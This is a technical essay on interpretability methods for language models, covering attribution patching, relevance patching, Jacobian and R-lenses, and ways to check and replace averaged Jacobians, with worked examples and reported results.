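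The derivative can mislead when attention is saturated. One remedy is to recalculate the attention weights exactly after each replacement and use the derivative only for what follows. Doing this for all the replacements takes less computing in total than two more runs of the model.

The other problem is cancellation within a single prompt. An activation can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the derivative overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. In two of the worst misses that Kramár and colleagues corrected, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times as large as the total. To break up the cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values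 of the resulting estimates.

Averaging over prompts made this second remedy less useful, because near-cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts. So averaging can help with errors that vary from prompt to prompt, at least when researchers average absolute values, as Kramár and colleagues did, but not when attention is saturated in every prompt, because the derivative is then too small every time.

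False alarms matter less, because a researcher can check the top candidates by patching them. To put an upper limit on any effect the shortcut may have missed, Kramár and colleagues patched random groups of the remaining components.

### Holding factors constant

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps the structure of attribution patching but replaces the derivative, using rules borrowed from an older technique for explaining classifiers. During the backward pass, it treats the divisor in each normalization layer and the nonlinear factor in each activation function as constants. Where two quantities are multiplied, it halves the derivative with respect to each. The model's forward computation stays the same.

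The product $a \cdot b$ shows what such rules gain and lose. The last row of the table holds $a$ constant instead of halving.

| Method | Slopes for $a$ and $b$ | Raise $a$ by 0.1 | Set $a$ to 0 | Set both to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change | | +0.5 | −10 | −10 |
| Derivative | 5 and 2 | +0.5 | −10 | −20 |
| Halving rule | 2.5 and 1 | +0.25 | −5 | −10 |
| Hold $a$ constant | 0 and 2 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

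The halving rule gives the exact change in a product when both factors are set to zero together, but only half the true change when the factors change slightly. The rule for normalization has a similar trade-off. When the first coordinate of (3, 4) is set to zero, the rule correctly predicts that the first output falls by 0.6 but misses the rise in the second.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the rules on sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", where the model has to answer "Jessica". The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual effects over 100 pairs of prompts, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

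| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The gains are large, especially for MLP outputs, where the derivative was sometimes useless. But for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, even the improved estimates track the real effects only loosely. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so estimates that were all half the true size, as the halving rule's are for small changes, would still have a correlation of 1 with the real effects.

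In a separate test on Pythia-70M, relevance patching needed only one backward pass to find groups of components that accounted for the model's grammar about as well as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps.

### Adding the curvature

Another remedy keeps the true derivative and adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

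$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute this term with one more backward pass per component. For large replacements, they divide the change into several steps and recalculate both terms at each step. On a saturated function like $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, the second derivatives at (1, 1) are also zero, so the method would help only with several steps, because the later ones start below the cap.

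The ratio of the second term to the first can also flag unreliable estimates. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its actual effect on the task with names but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. The head's ratio was 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the threshold caught 89% of estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

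The next table shows the average error for the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
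| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

In the first two rows, curvature explains most of the error. In Pythia, one step made the estimate much worse because the replacement was too large for a single expansion.

The last row is harder to explain. Integrated gradients here averages the derivative between the two activations, so with enough steps it should give the exact effect, yet two different methods both have an error of about 40%. Zhang and Wang attribute the main error to nonlinearity in the layers after the replacement, but if both methods have nearly converged, something else must cause most of the remaining error on factual prompts. The gradient calculation and the actual replacement may differ in some detail, or the output may change so abruptly between the two activations that both methods miss it.

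Zhang and Wang also argue that earlier remedies fail because they correct only the curvature at the patched component, which had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the whole path to the output. The argument doesn't apply to relevance patching, which changes the backward pass in every later layer. Their comparison leaves out both relevance patching and the corrections by Kramár and colleagues.

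### How far the straight line reaches

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured how far single layers of current language models stay approximately linear. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.1 8B. They took the vector that one layer adds to the residual stream, added a fraction of it again, and compared the next layer's actual response with the one its Jacobian predicted. Across 46 Jacobians, the error was about 5% of the response when the added fraction was up to about a tenth.

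Replacing an activation or removing a concept usually changes the residual stream by much more than a push of that size. The 5% error also covers only one layer, while the Jacobian lens differentiates through dozens, and a small error over one step can grow over many, as it did in tangent linear weather forecasts. However, the 5% applies only to what the layer adds. The direct path through the residual stream is exactly linear, so the error in the whole stream after one layer can be smaller.

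The same experiments suggest when it would be larger. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. Patrawala and colleagues studied the fifty strongest directions in a layer's contribution, which account for at least 15% of its variance. Where this correction was active, the next layer responded to a push along many of these directions with close to −1 times that push, almost cancelling it.

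When two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one becomes a large relative error in their sum, as also happens in attribution patching. Suppose the direct path contributes 1 and the next layer's true response is −0.95, so the total effect is 0.05. If the Jacobian gives −1 for that response, an error of about 5%, the predicted total is 0.

The correction also weakens for very large pushes. Patrawala and colleagues found that it began to diminish once they added more than twice the previous layer's contribution. A strong push may therefore persist where the derivative predicts that a weak one would vanish, which may be one reason steering a model often requires very large changes.

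### The R-lens

The R-lens applies the rules of relevance patching to the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, which credits the R-lens to Blank and colleagues (2026), describes the difference in terms of the factors in each backward pass. If $D_k$ is the ordinary Jacobian of layer $k$ and $\widetilde D_k$ is the version with some factors held constant, the two matrices are

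$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}[D_L \cdots D_{\ell+1}], \qquad R_\ell = \mathbb{E}[\widetilde D_L \cdots \widetilde D_{\ell+1}]$$

The R-lens keeps the ordinary derivative for attention. In mixture-of-experts models, it also holds the choice of sub-networks constant. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted matrices, builds both lenses from the same 25 prompts and the same forward computation, so any difference between them comes from the backward rules.

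The developers scored the two lenses by how often a known concept was among the top ten tokens, averaged over layers and five kinds of prompt. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It did better in all the other models, both over the first half of the layers and over all layers. The advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. This fits the idea that errors build up over many layers, but larger models usually differ in more than depth.

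The readouts differed most in early layers. At the word "Jordan" in a sentence about the athlete, the R-lens gave "basketball" at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens gave it only at layer 20. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, but the Jacobian lens never showed it there. The R-lens also gave far fewer meaningless tokens.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the developers removed the intermediate concept's direction at the next-to-last token on 30 multi-step questions. Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens or logit lens direction in nearly all models. The only exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models, when the developers removed the direction from just the first half of the layers.

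These results show that an early layer can contain information even when the Jacobian lens gives a meaningless readout. The developers go further and conclude that early layers contain some concepts the model could put into words. The evidence for that is weaker, because in their clearest examples the concept is closely associated with the current word, as basketball is with "Jordan", Japan with "sushi", and Italy with "Verona". A fixed matrix could turn the representation of "Jordan" into "basketball" even if the model hadn't yet made the connection.

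The ablations don't rule this out. If the "Italy" direction overlaps with the representation of the input word "Verona", removing it damages that representation too. A better test would use the same word in another context, such as "Jordan" in an article about the Middle East. If an early readout still gave "basketball", the matrix would probably be supplying the association. Swapping "Italy" for another country at an early layer would also help, since a model that already uses the concept should give the answer for the new country.

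The R-lens is no longer an average derivative, so it isn't guaranteed to predict the average effect of a small push. In the product example, the halving rule gives half the correct rate.

### Exact reconstruction at one input

Golden reproduced a model's output with a "detached" Jacobian, which treats even more quantities as constant than the R-lens does, including the attention weights. It has one matrix for each input token. The error is about one in a million with 32-bit numbers and one in a thousand with 16-bit numbers, so most of it is probably rounding. Golden applied the method to models from six families, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

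Such accuracy seems to imply that the matrices capture the computation, but many other matrices would be just as accurate. For any input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix

$$A = \frac{y\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

satisfies $Ax = y$ exactly. Anyone can write it down from the input and output without looking inside the network. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each token's matrix has about 9.4 million entries, while the output supplies only 3,072 numbers to match.

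The same caution applies to interpreting the matrices. On the prompt about the bridge out of Marin, Golden found that the strongest output directions corresponded to likely next words such as "most", and the strongest input directions to words in the prompt such as "bridge". The matrix $A$ would give much the same result, since its only output direction is the output itself and its only input direction is the input. But Golden's matrices come from the model's weights, and some of their other directions correspond to related terms such as the Golden Gate Bridge. These other directions are more informative than the exact reconstruction.

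Holding factors constant also makes the matrices unreliable for new inputs. For gated MLPs, Golden holds the gate constant, as in the last row of the table for $a \cdot b$. That row reproduces the output of 10 exactly, but it predicts no change when $a$ falls to 0, even though the output also falls to 0. Because attention is held constant too, the matrices can't show how a different word would change where the model attends. A researcher has to run the model on the new prompt to find out what happens when "Marin" becomes "Oakland".

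## How can a researcher check an average, and what can replace it?

A researcher can test a mean Jacobian in several ways before relying on it, and most of the tests take less computation than the averaging did. If there is a problem, the researcher can use other descriptions of the network that keep some of what the average discards, though these usually take more computation or are harder to interpret.

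### Agreement between contexts

The test that needs the least compute is the consistency ratio from earlier, which divides the squared length of the mean response to a direction $v$ by the mean squared length of the individual responses. Forward-mode differentiation computes the response $r_c = J_c v$ in context $c$ in one pass, by carrying $v$ through the later layers alongside the activations. Computing the full Jacobian $J_c$ would take thousands of backward passes.

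Ostrow and colleagues note that the squared length of a mean response equals the average overlap between the responses in two independently chosen contexts:

$$\|\mathbb{E}[J_c v]\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_{c,c'}\langle J_c v,\, J_{c'} v\rangle$$

This identity suggests a way to remove the small-sample bias in the ratio. The ordinary estimate of the left-hand side includes each context's overlap with itself, which is never negative, so it comes out too high. Leaving those terms out gives

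$$\frac{\big\|\sum_c r_c\big\|^2 - \sum_c \|r_c\|^2}{n(n-1)}$$

for $n$ contexts. If the responses really do cancel, this estimate averages to zero with ten prompts as well as with a thousand.

A low ratio shows that contexts disagree, but it doesn't show whether any of them reverse the effect. If a slope is 1 in 64% of contexts and 0 in the rest, the ratio is 0.64, the same as for the gate that is reversed in one context in ten, even though this slope never has the wrong sign. Context coherence distinguishes the two cases because it is 1 for the slope and 0.8 for the gate. When the responses are vectors, low coherence can also mean that they are at right angles to each other. Plotting the overlap of each context's response with the mean response distinguishes perpendicular responses from reversed ones, because a negative overlap marks a context where the average has the effect reversed.

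### Separate averages for separate kinds of text

Computing separate averages for code, poetry and news can reveal differences that the researcher thought to look for. The data are often already available. Ostrow and colleagues, for example, could have computed a separate mean for each of their 16 datasets from 48 matrices. To judge whether two means differ meaningfully, a researcher needs to know how much the means of two halves of the same dataset differ. The earlier comparison of English and Chinese lenses included such a baseline.

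Grouping misses any dependence that is spread evenly across the groups, and it can detect a problem without identifying it. Suppose code makes up 20% of the texts, and the gate is reversed in 30% of code but only 5% of prose. The overall rate is still 10%. The average slopes are 0.4 for code and 0.9 for prose, so the researcher learns that code differs from prose. But both averages are positive, and neither matches the true slope in any context.

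### Real changes of growing size

The most direct test is to change the activations, run the remaining layers, and compare the result with the prediction. *U-Space* steers models by adding a direction $u$ of length 1 to the residual stream, with a size set as a fraction $\lambda$ of the activation's own length:

$$\tilde h = h + \lambda\,\|h\|\,u$$

Writing a perturbation as $\lambda\|h\|u$ makes $\lambda$ comparable across positions, layers and models. To test a mean Jacobian $\bar J$, a researcher can start with $\lambda = 0.01$ and keep doubling it, each time comparing the actual change in the output with $\lambda\|h\|\bar J u$ on inputs left out of the average. Errors at the smallest values of $\lambda$ mean the slope differs between contexts, while errors that appear only as $\lambda$ grows mean the function curves.

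The researcher should record the error for each input as well as the average. Scaling the push to the activation's length weakens the mean Jacobian's guarantee for the average effect. Normalization layers make a network less sensitive to a fixed push where activations are long, and those activations get the biggest pushes.

This test covers only the directions and contexts a researcher tries, and its result depends on how they edit the model and what they measure. Wang and Reid (2026) showed how much these choices matter in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. They fitted Jacobian lenses to Mamba models, which carry information between tokens with a running state instead of attention. They compared two ways of replacing one concept (lens direction $a$) with another (lens direction $b$). Exchange swaps the amounts of the two concepts in the activation. Sign-guarded steering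 adds $|x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$ to the activation $x$, so it pushes towards $b$ even when the activation's component along $a$ is negative.

In Nemotron 3.5, an NVIDIA model that combines Mamba layers with attention, exchange put the new concept among the top five next tokens in 130 of 621 trials, while sign-guarded steering did so in all 621. But when a question required the model to use the new concept, sign-guarded steering often made it output the concept itself instead of the answer. For example, if the swap is from Einstein to Newton and the question asks for the scientist's first name, the model should answer "Isaac", not "Newton". The two methods also made changes of different sizes, which may account for some of the gain.

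### Sample size, outliers and coverage

Refitting the average on more text, or on two separate halves of the same text, shows how much of it is sampling noise. A difference between two published lenses could come from the number of prompts, the positions skipped or the layer at which they stop. For example, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* used 25 prompts, skipped the first 4 positions and stopped at the second-to-last layer, while Wang and Reid used 1,000 prompts, skipped the first 16 positions and went to the last layer.

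A result can be stable even if the test behind it measures the wrong thing. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in five further tests, including one with more data. In GPT-2 medium, its only win in the main comparison was by a single rank, 220 against 221. The further tests make it unlikely that the result came from an unlucky sample, but they can't rule out the objection that next-token prediction is a poor test of this lens.

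The choice of layers can matter as much as the choice of text. Wang and Reid gave Mamba models a list of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five tokens for the running state at any tested layer. In Mamba-1, the count was 0.3 when they tested a few layers and 7.5 when they tested 63. An apparent trend across Mamba generations disappeared once they tested the same share of layers in each.

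### Simpler rivals and random controls

Comparing the mean Jacobian with the logit lens shows whether accounting for the later layers adds anything. But the logit lens is a weak baseline in some models. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which it failed entirely on BLOOM and OPT, so outperforming it there would prove little. A regression map fitted to the same activations and outputs is a stronger baseline. If it differs from the mean Jacobian, the cause may be correlated context or curvature, and a researcher can't tell which from the comparison alone.

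A researcher can edit along random directions to test whether any edit of the same size would have worked as well. When Wang and Reid edited Mamba-3's running state along lens directions, the model gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 19 of 90 two-step questions, compared with 1 of 90 for control directions.

They also used a scrambled control for readouts, which shuffles the coordinates of the running state before applying the lens. This keeps the number of coordinates but destroys their meaning. The table gives scores for recovering known concepts in Mamba-2, where 1 is perfect.

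| Task | Residual stream alone | Running state added | Scrambled state added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | 0.475 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Typos | 0.303 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Associations | 0.058 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

In the poetry task, adding the running state almost quadruples the score, but adding a scrambled state triples it, so most of the gain is not evidence that the state contains the concept. The score uses a concept's best rank over 63 layers, so noisier readouts may have more chances to include the concept.

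Rankings also depend on whether the comparison uses readouts or edits. In Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary transformer, the Jacobian lens recovered concepts better than the logit and tuned lenses did, but swapping concepts gave the requested answer to only 5 of 90 questions. In Nemotron, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on only one of six recovery tasks, yet the edits worked on 15 of the 90 questions. The models' ability explains part of the difference in edit success, since Pythia could answer only 19 of the unedited questions and Nemotron answered 49.

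### The checks applied to the gate

Suppose a researcher studies $y = g \cdot x$ without knowing that $g$ exists or that it is −1 in one context in ten.

| Check | Result | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency ratio | 0.64 | Contexts differ |
| Context coherence | 0.8 | Some signs are reversed |
| Overlap of each response with the mean | Negative in 10% of contexts | Which contexts are reversed |
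| Separate averages, split by an unrelated topic | 0.8 and 0.8 | Nothing |
| Separate averages, split by $g$ | +1 and −1 | The reversal and its cause |
| Average effect of a push | As predicted at every size | Nothing |
| Effect of a push on each input | Wrong sign in 10% of inputs | Which inputs are reversed |
| More data | Settles at 0.8 | Nothing |
| Median slope | 1 | The slopes are lopsided |
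| Regression map | 0.8 | Nothing |
| Direction that the network ignores | 0 | Only that $x$ matters |

Large pushes are no more informative than small ones, because $y$ is exactly linear in $x$ within each context. The number of inputs matters more. The chance that none has a reversed gate is 12% with 20 new inputs and about 0.5% with 50.

Reducing the influence of outliers makes the problem worse in this example. The median slope is 1, which is correct in 90% of contexts but doesn't show that the other 10% differ. Dropping the lowest tenth of the slopes as outliers would remove the contexts that the researcher needs to find. A gap between the mean and the median is a reason to look at individual contexts before removing any.

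Only a split on $g$ explains the reversal. The other successful checks produce a list of reversed contexts, and the researcher still has to work out what those contexts have in common.

### One matrix per cluster

If the Jacobian differs between groups of inputs, a researcher can keep one matrix for each group. Within cluster $k$, with mean activation $\mu_k$, mean output $\bar f_k$ and mean Jacobian $J_k$, the approximation is

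$$f(h) \approx \bar f_k + J_k\,(h - \mu_k)$$

Weighting the matrices by the clusters' shares $p_k$ and adding them up gives back the overall mean Jacobian $\bar J$. The variation in the response to a direction $v$ also splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|Jv - \bar J v\|^2 = \sum_k p_k\,\|J_k v - \bar J v\|^2 + \sum_k p_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|Jv - J_k v\|^2 \,\big|\, k\big]$$

The first sum is the variation that the clusters capture, and the second is the variation that remains within them. If the second sum is nearly as large as the total, the clusters capture little of the variation.

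*Flash-Jacobian* (2026) applies the same regional approach to single layers of three smaller models, Qwen-3.5-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini, using a representative Jacobian for each cluster of tokens. In all three models, these matrices described the middle layers best and the layers near the end badly. The preprint attributes the poor fit near the end to how gates inside the layers behave, rather than to tokens being far from the centre of their cluster.

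The clusters had recognizable contents, such as function words or the first pieces of surnames. But pushing along their main directions mostly suppressed tokens that mark boundaries in the text, and this effect on probability was about 400 times larger than the promotion of related words. So recognizable contents did not guarantee a meaningful effect. This is weak evidence either way, because the preprint's author warns that this version contains inaccuracies.

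Choosing the clusters is the main difficulty. For the gate, suppose the researcher observes both $x$ and $g$ and looks for two compact clusters. Splitting $x$ at zero removes 0.64 of the total variance of 1.36, while splitting on $g$ removes only 0.36. A standard clustering method would therefore split on $x$, giving two clusters with a slope of 0.8 each. The researcher could find the gate by clustering the responses instead of the activations, but would then need the response, or a rule that predicts it, to assign a new input to a cluster.

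Storage also grows quickly. For a model with 4,096 coordinates and 32 layers, using 50 clusters per layer requires storing about 27 billion numbers, more than three times the number of weights in an eight-billion-parameter model. Each matrix is also estimated from less data, and the predicted output can jump when an activation crosses from one cluster to the next.

### Switching linear models

Recurrent networks suggested another way to choose where to linearize. Such a network applies the same update $F$ at every time step, and researchers have often studied it around its fixed points, the states $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged. Near one of them, with the external input held constant,

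$$h_t \approx h^* + J_F(h^*)\,(h_{t-1} - h^*)$$

A switching linear model uses several linear rules and switches between them as the state moves. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, trained a recurrent network together with an auxiliary function that finds its fixed points. The linear rules come from first-order Taylor expansions of the network around those points. Because all the matrices come from one network, they share parameters, and the expansion points can form a continuous surface instead of a short list, so researchers don't have to choose a number of clusters.

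Smith and colleagues validated the model on two synthetic tasks. Because the researcher trains the network and its linear description together, the method doesn't directly explain a network that already exists. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so it has no single update whose fixed points a researcher could find.

### Squaring before averaging

Effects of opposite sign can't cancel if we square them first. Averaging $J^\top J$ in place of $J$ gives a matrix with

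$$C = \mathbb{E}[J^\top J], \qquad v^\top C\,v = \mathbb{E}\|Jv\|^2$$

The diagonal of $C$ holds the mean squared slopes that appeared earlier as upper bounds on Sobol indices. The off-diagonal entries let us find the most influential directions, not only the most influential coordinates. The output changes most along the eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest eigenvalues, which span what engineers call the active subspace. For standard normal inputs, the Poincaré inequality guarantees that the best function of the directions we keep misses at most as much output variance as the sum of the eigenvalues we drop.

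For $y = g \cdot x$, the derivatives with respect to $x$ and $g$ are $g$ and $x$, respectively. Both have a mean square of 1 and are uncorrelated, so $C$ is the identity matrix. $C$ therefore gives the gate $g$ as much weight as $x$, whereas the mean Jacobian gave the gate none.

But $C$ is the same whether the gate is reversed in 10% of contexts, half of them, or none. $C$ also discards the direction of the output. If a push raises "Paris" in some contexts and "Rome" in others, $C$ can be the same as if the push always raised "Paris". The average of $JJ^\top$ keeps the output directions but loses the input directions that produced them.

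Using $C$ and the mean Jacobian together recovers some of this information:

$$\mathbb{E}[J^\top J] - \bar J^\top \bar J = \mathbb{E}\big[(J - \bar J)^\top (J - \bar J)\big]$$

The difference measures what averaging removed, and its leading eigenvectors are the directions whose effects vary most between contexts. For the gate, the difference is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.36 for $x$ and 1 for $g$, so its leading eigenvector lies along $g$. The difference is therefore useful for finding gates, provided the gate is among the inputs.

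A researcher can compute $C$ without forming full Jacobians. If $u$ is a random vector of independent values with mean 0 and variance 1, one backward pass gives $J^\top u$, and the average of $(J^\top u)(J^\top u)^\top$ over many passes is $C$.

Machine-learning researchers call the version for a single output the average gradient outer product. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built the recursive feature machine around it. This algorithm fits a predictor to labelled examples, computes the matrix from the predictor's gradients, and uses the matrix to measure distances between examples, so that influential directions count for more. It then refits the predictor and repeats the process.

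*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses the algorithm to learn directions for concepts from a language model's activations. It recommends the algorithm when the label depends on only a few directions but a linear probe can't capture that dependence because the dependence is curved or involves more than one direction. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) includes the algorithm among five ways to extract such directions, along with simpler ones such as taking the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

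These gradients come from the fitted predictor, not the language model. They show which directions carry information about the label, but testing whether later layers use those directions requires a separate intervention.

Squaring also leaves the sign of the direction undetermined. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) takes the leading eigenvector and orients it so that activations along it correlate positively with the labels. This works if the concept gets stronger in one direction. But suppose the label is 1 whenever some coordinate is far from zero on either side. If the coordinate is spread symmetrically, its average is the same in both classes, so a method that compares class averages misses it, while the squared gradients find it. Its correlation with the label is also zero, so the orientation rule doesn't determine a sign, and no single sign would be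 right for steering.

### Weighting by activity

Most contexts tell us little about a concept that is absent from them. A mean Jacobian counts them all equally, but we can instead weight each context by the strength $a(h)$ of the concept:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a(h)\,J_f(h)\,v]}{\mathbb{E}[a(h)]}$$

In the earlier ablation example, where a concept was present in 1% of contexts, the estimate from the mean slope was 100 times smaller than the true effect of removing the concept. The activity-weighted slope is 1, and multiplying it by the concept's average strength of 0.1 gives the correct average drop.

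Anthropic researchers used a related weighting in their 2025 work on tracing circuits. They replaced a model's MLPs with a trained approximation with millions of features, each active on few inputs. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to it at later ones. The direct path from a source feature $i$ to a target feature $j$ therefore has a weight $V_{ij}$ that is the same in every context.

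Those weights were hard to interpret because so many features share one residual stream. Two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the connection never affects the output. The researchers therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of joint activity:

$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

The fraction is the average strength of the source, with each context weighted by how active the target is. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the largest raw weights mostly connected it to unrelated concepts, while many more of the largest adjusted weights made sense. Restricting the analysis to features active on two-digit addition problems also made most connections interpretable, without weighting. However, these examples don't show that the adjusted weights predict the effects of interventions.

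The adjustment hides inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero however strong the inhibition is. Some connections with tiny raw weights also got large adjusted weights, so joint activity can affect the adjusted weight more than the raw weight does. The formula leaves out paths through attention. The method also takes a lot of work to set up, because the researchers had to train the replacement features first. Those features reproduce the original model only approximately.

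### Polynomial expansions

The remaining option is to keep more terms of the Taylor series. For the gate, expanding around $g = 0.8$ and $x = 0$ gives

$$g \cdot x = 0.8\,x + (g - 0.8)\,x$$

The first term is the mean slope's prediction, and the second-order term corrects all of its error. Applying this expansion directly to a language model is impractical, because the second derivatives of a map with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs form a table of about 69 billion numbers at each expansion point.

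Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, avoid such tables by expanding selected paths through the network. A jet is a Taylor series cut off at order $k$. Two linear layers show what the decomposition looks like when it is exact:

$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1$$

The four terms correspond to skipping both layers, using only the first, using only the second, and using both. For nonlinear layers, Chen and colleagues expand each layer around the separate contributions to the residual stream and take a weighted average of the expansions. They put whatever this leaves out into a remainder. The logit lens is the order-zero case, where the later layers' contributions drop out.

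The decomposition's accuracy depends heavily on the weights. For $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2)$ with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = -1$, the first-order expansion around $x_1$ gives the correct output of 2 and the one around $x_2$ gives 0, so all the weight should go to the first. With $x_2 = -5$, the correct output is 0 and the expansions give −2 and 0, so all the weight should go to the second. The decomposition can be exact in both cases, but only because the weights change with the input, which moves the dependence on context from the slope to the weights.

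In tests on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, the combined expansions had an average cosine similarity close to 1 with the models' actual token scores over 100 sentences. Cosine similarity ignores errors in overall size, and some of the agreement comes from fitting, because Chen and colleagues could optimize the expansions' weights to match the output on each input. They also found that orders above zero gave more meaningful readouts than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

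They also used short paths to list the word pairs that a model favours, without text data. In OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B, they found MLPs that promote endings such as "-ing", and removing these MLPs lowered the scores for those endings. They then compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version. A standard toxicity score fell from 21.25 to 0 after chat training, but the total weight on toxic word pairs fell by only 2%. Hard prompts still produced toxic text 84% of the time, down from 88%, which supports the conclusion that training had mostly hidden the toxic associations. However, these experiments used order zero, so they are not evidence for the terms that contain derivatives.

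Each evaluation takes one forward pass per expansion point, plus backward passes in proportion to the order. A complete expansion has $2^L$ paths for $L$ layers, or about 4.3 billion for a 32-layer model, so a researcher must choose which ones to study. A researcher can list word pairs for a whole vocabulary, but longer sequences quickly become too numerous, and Chen and colleagues stopped at three tokens. Raising the order doesn't necessarily shrink the remainder, because a single layer's contribution can be far from the whole residual stream, and a Taylor series may be inaccurate that far from its expansion point.
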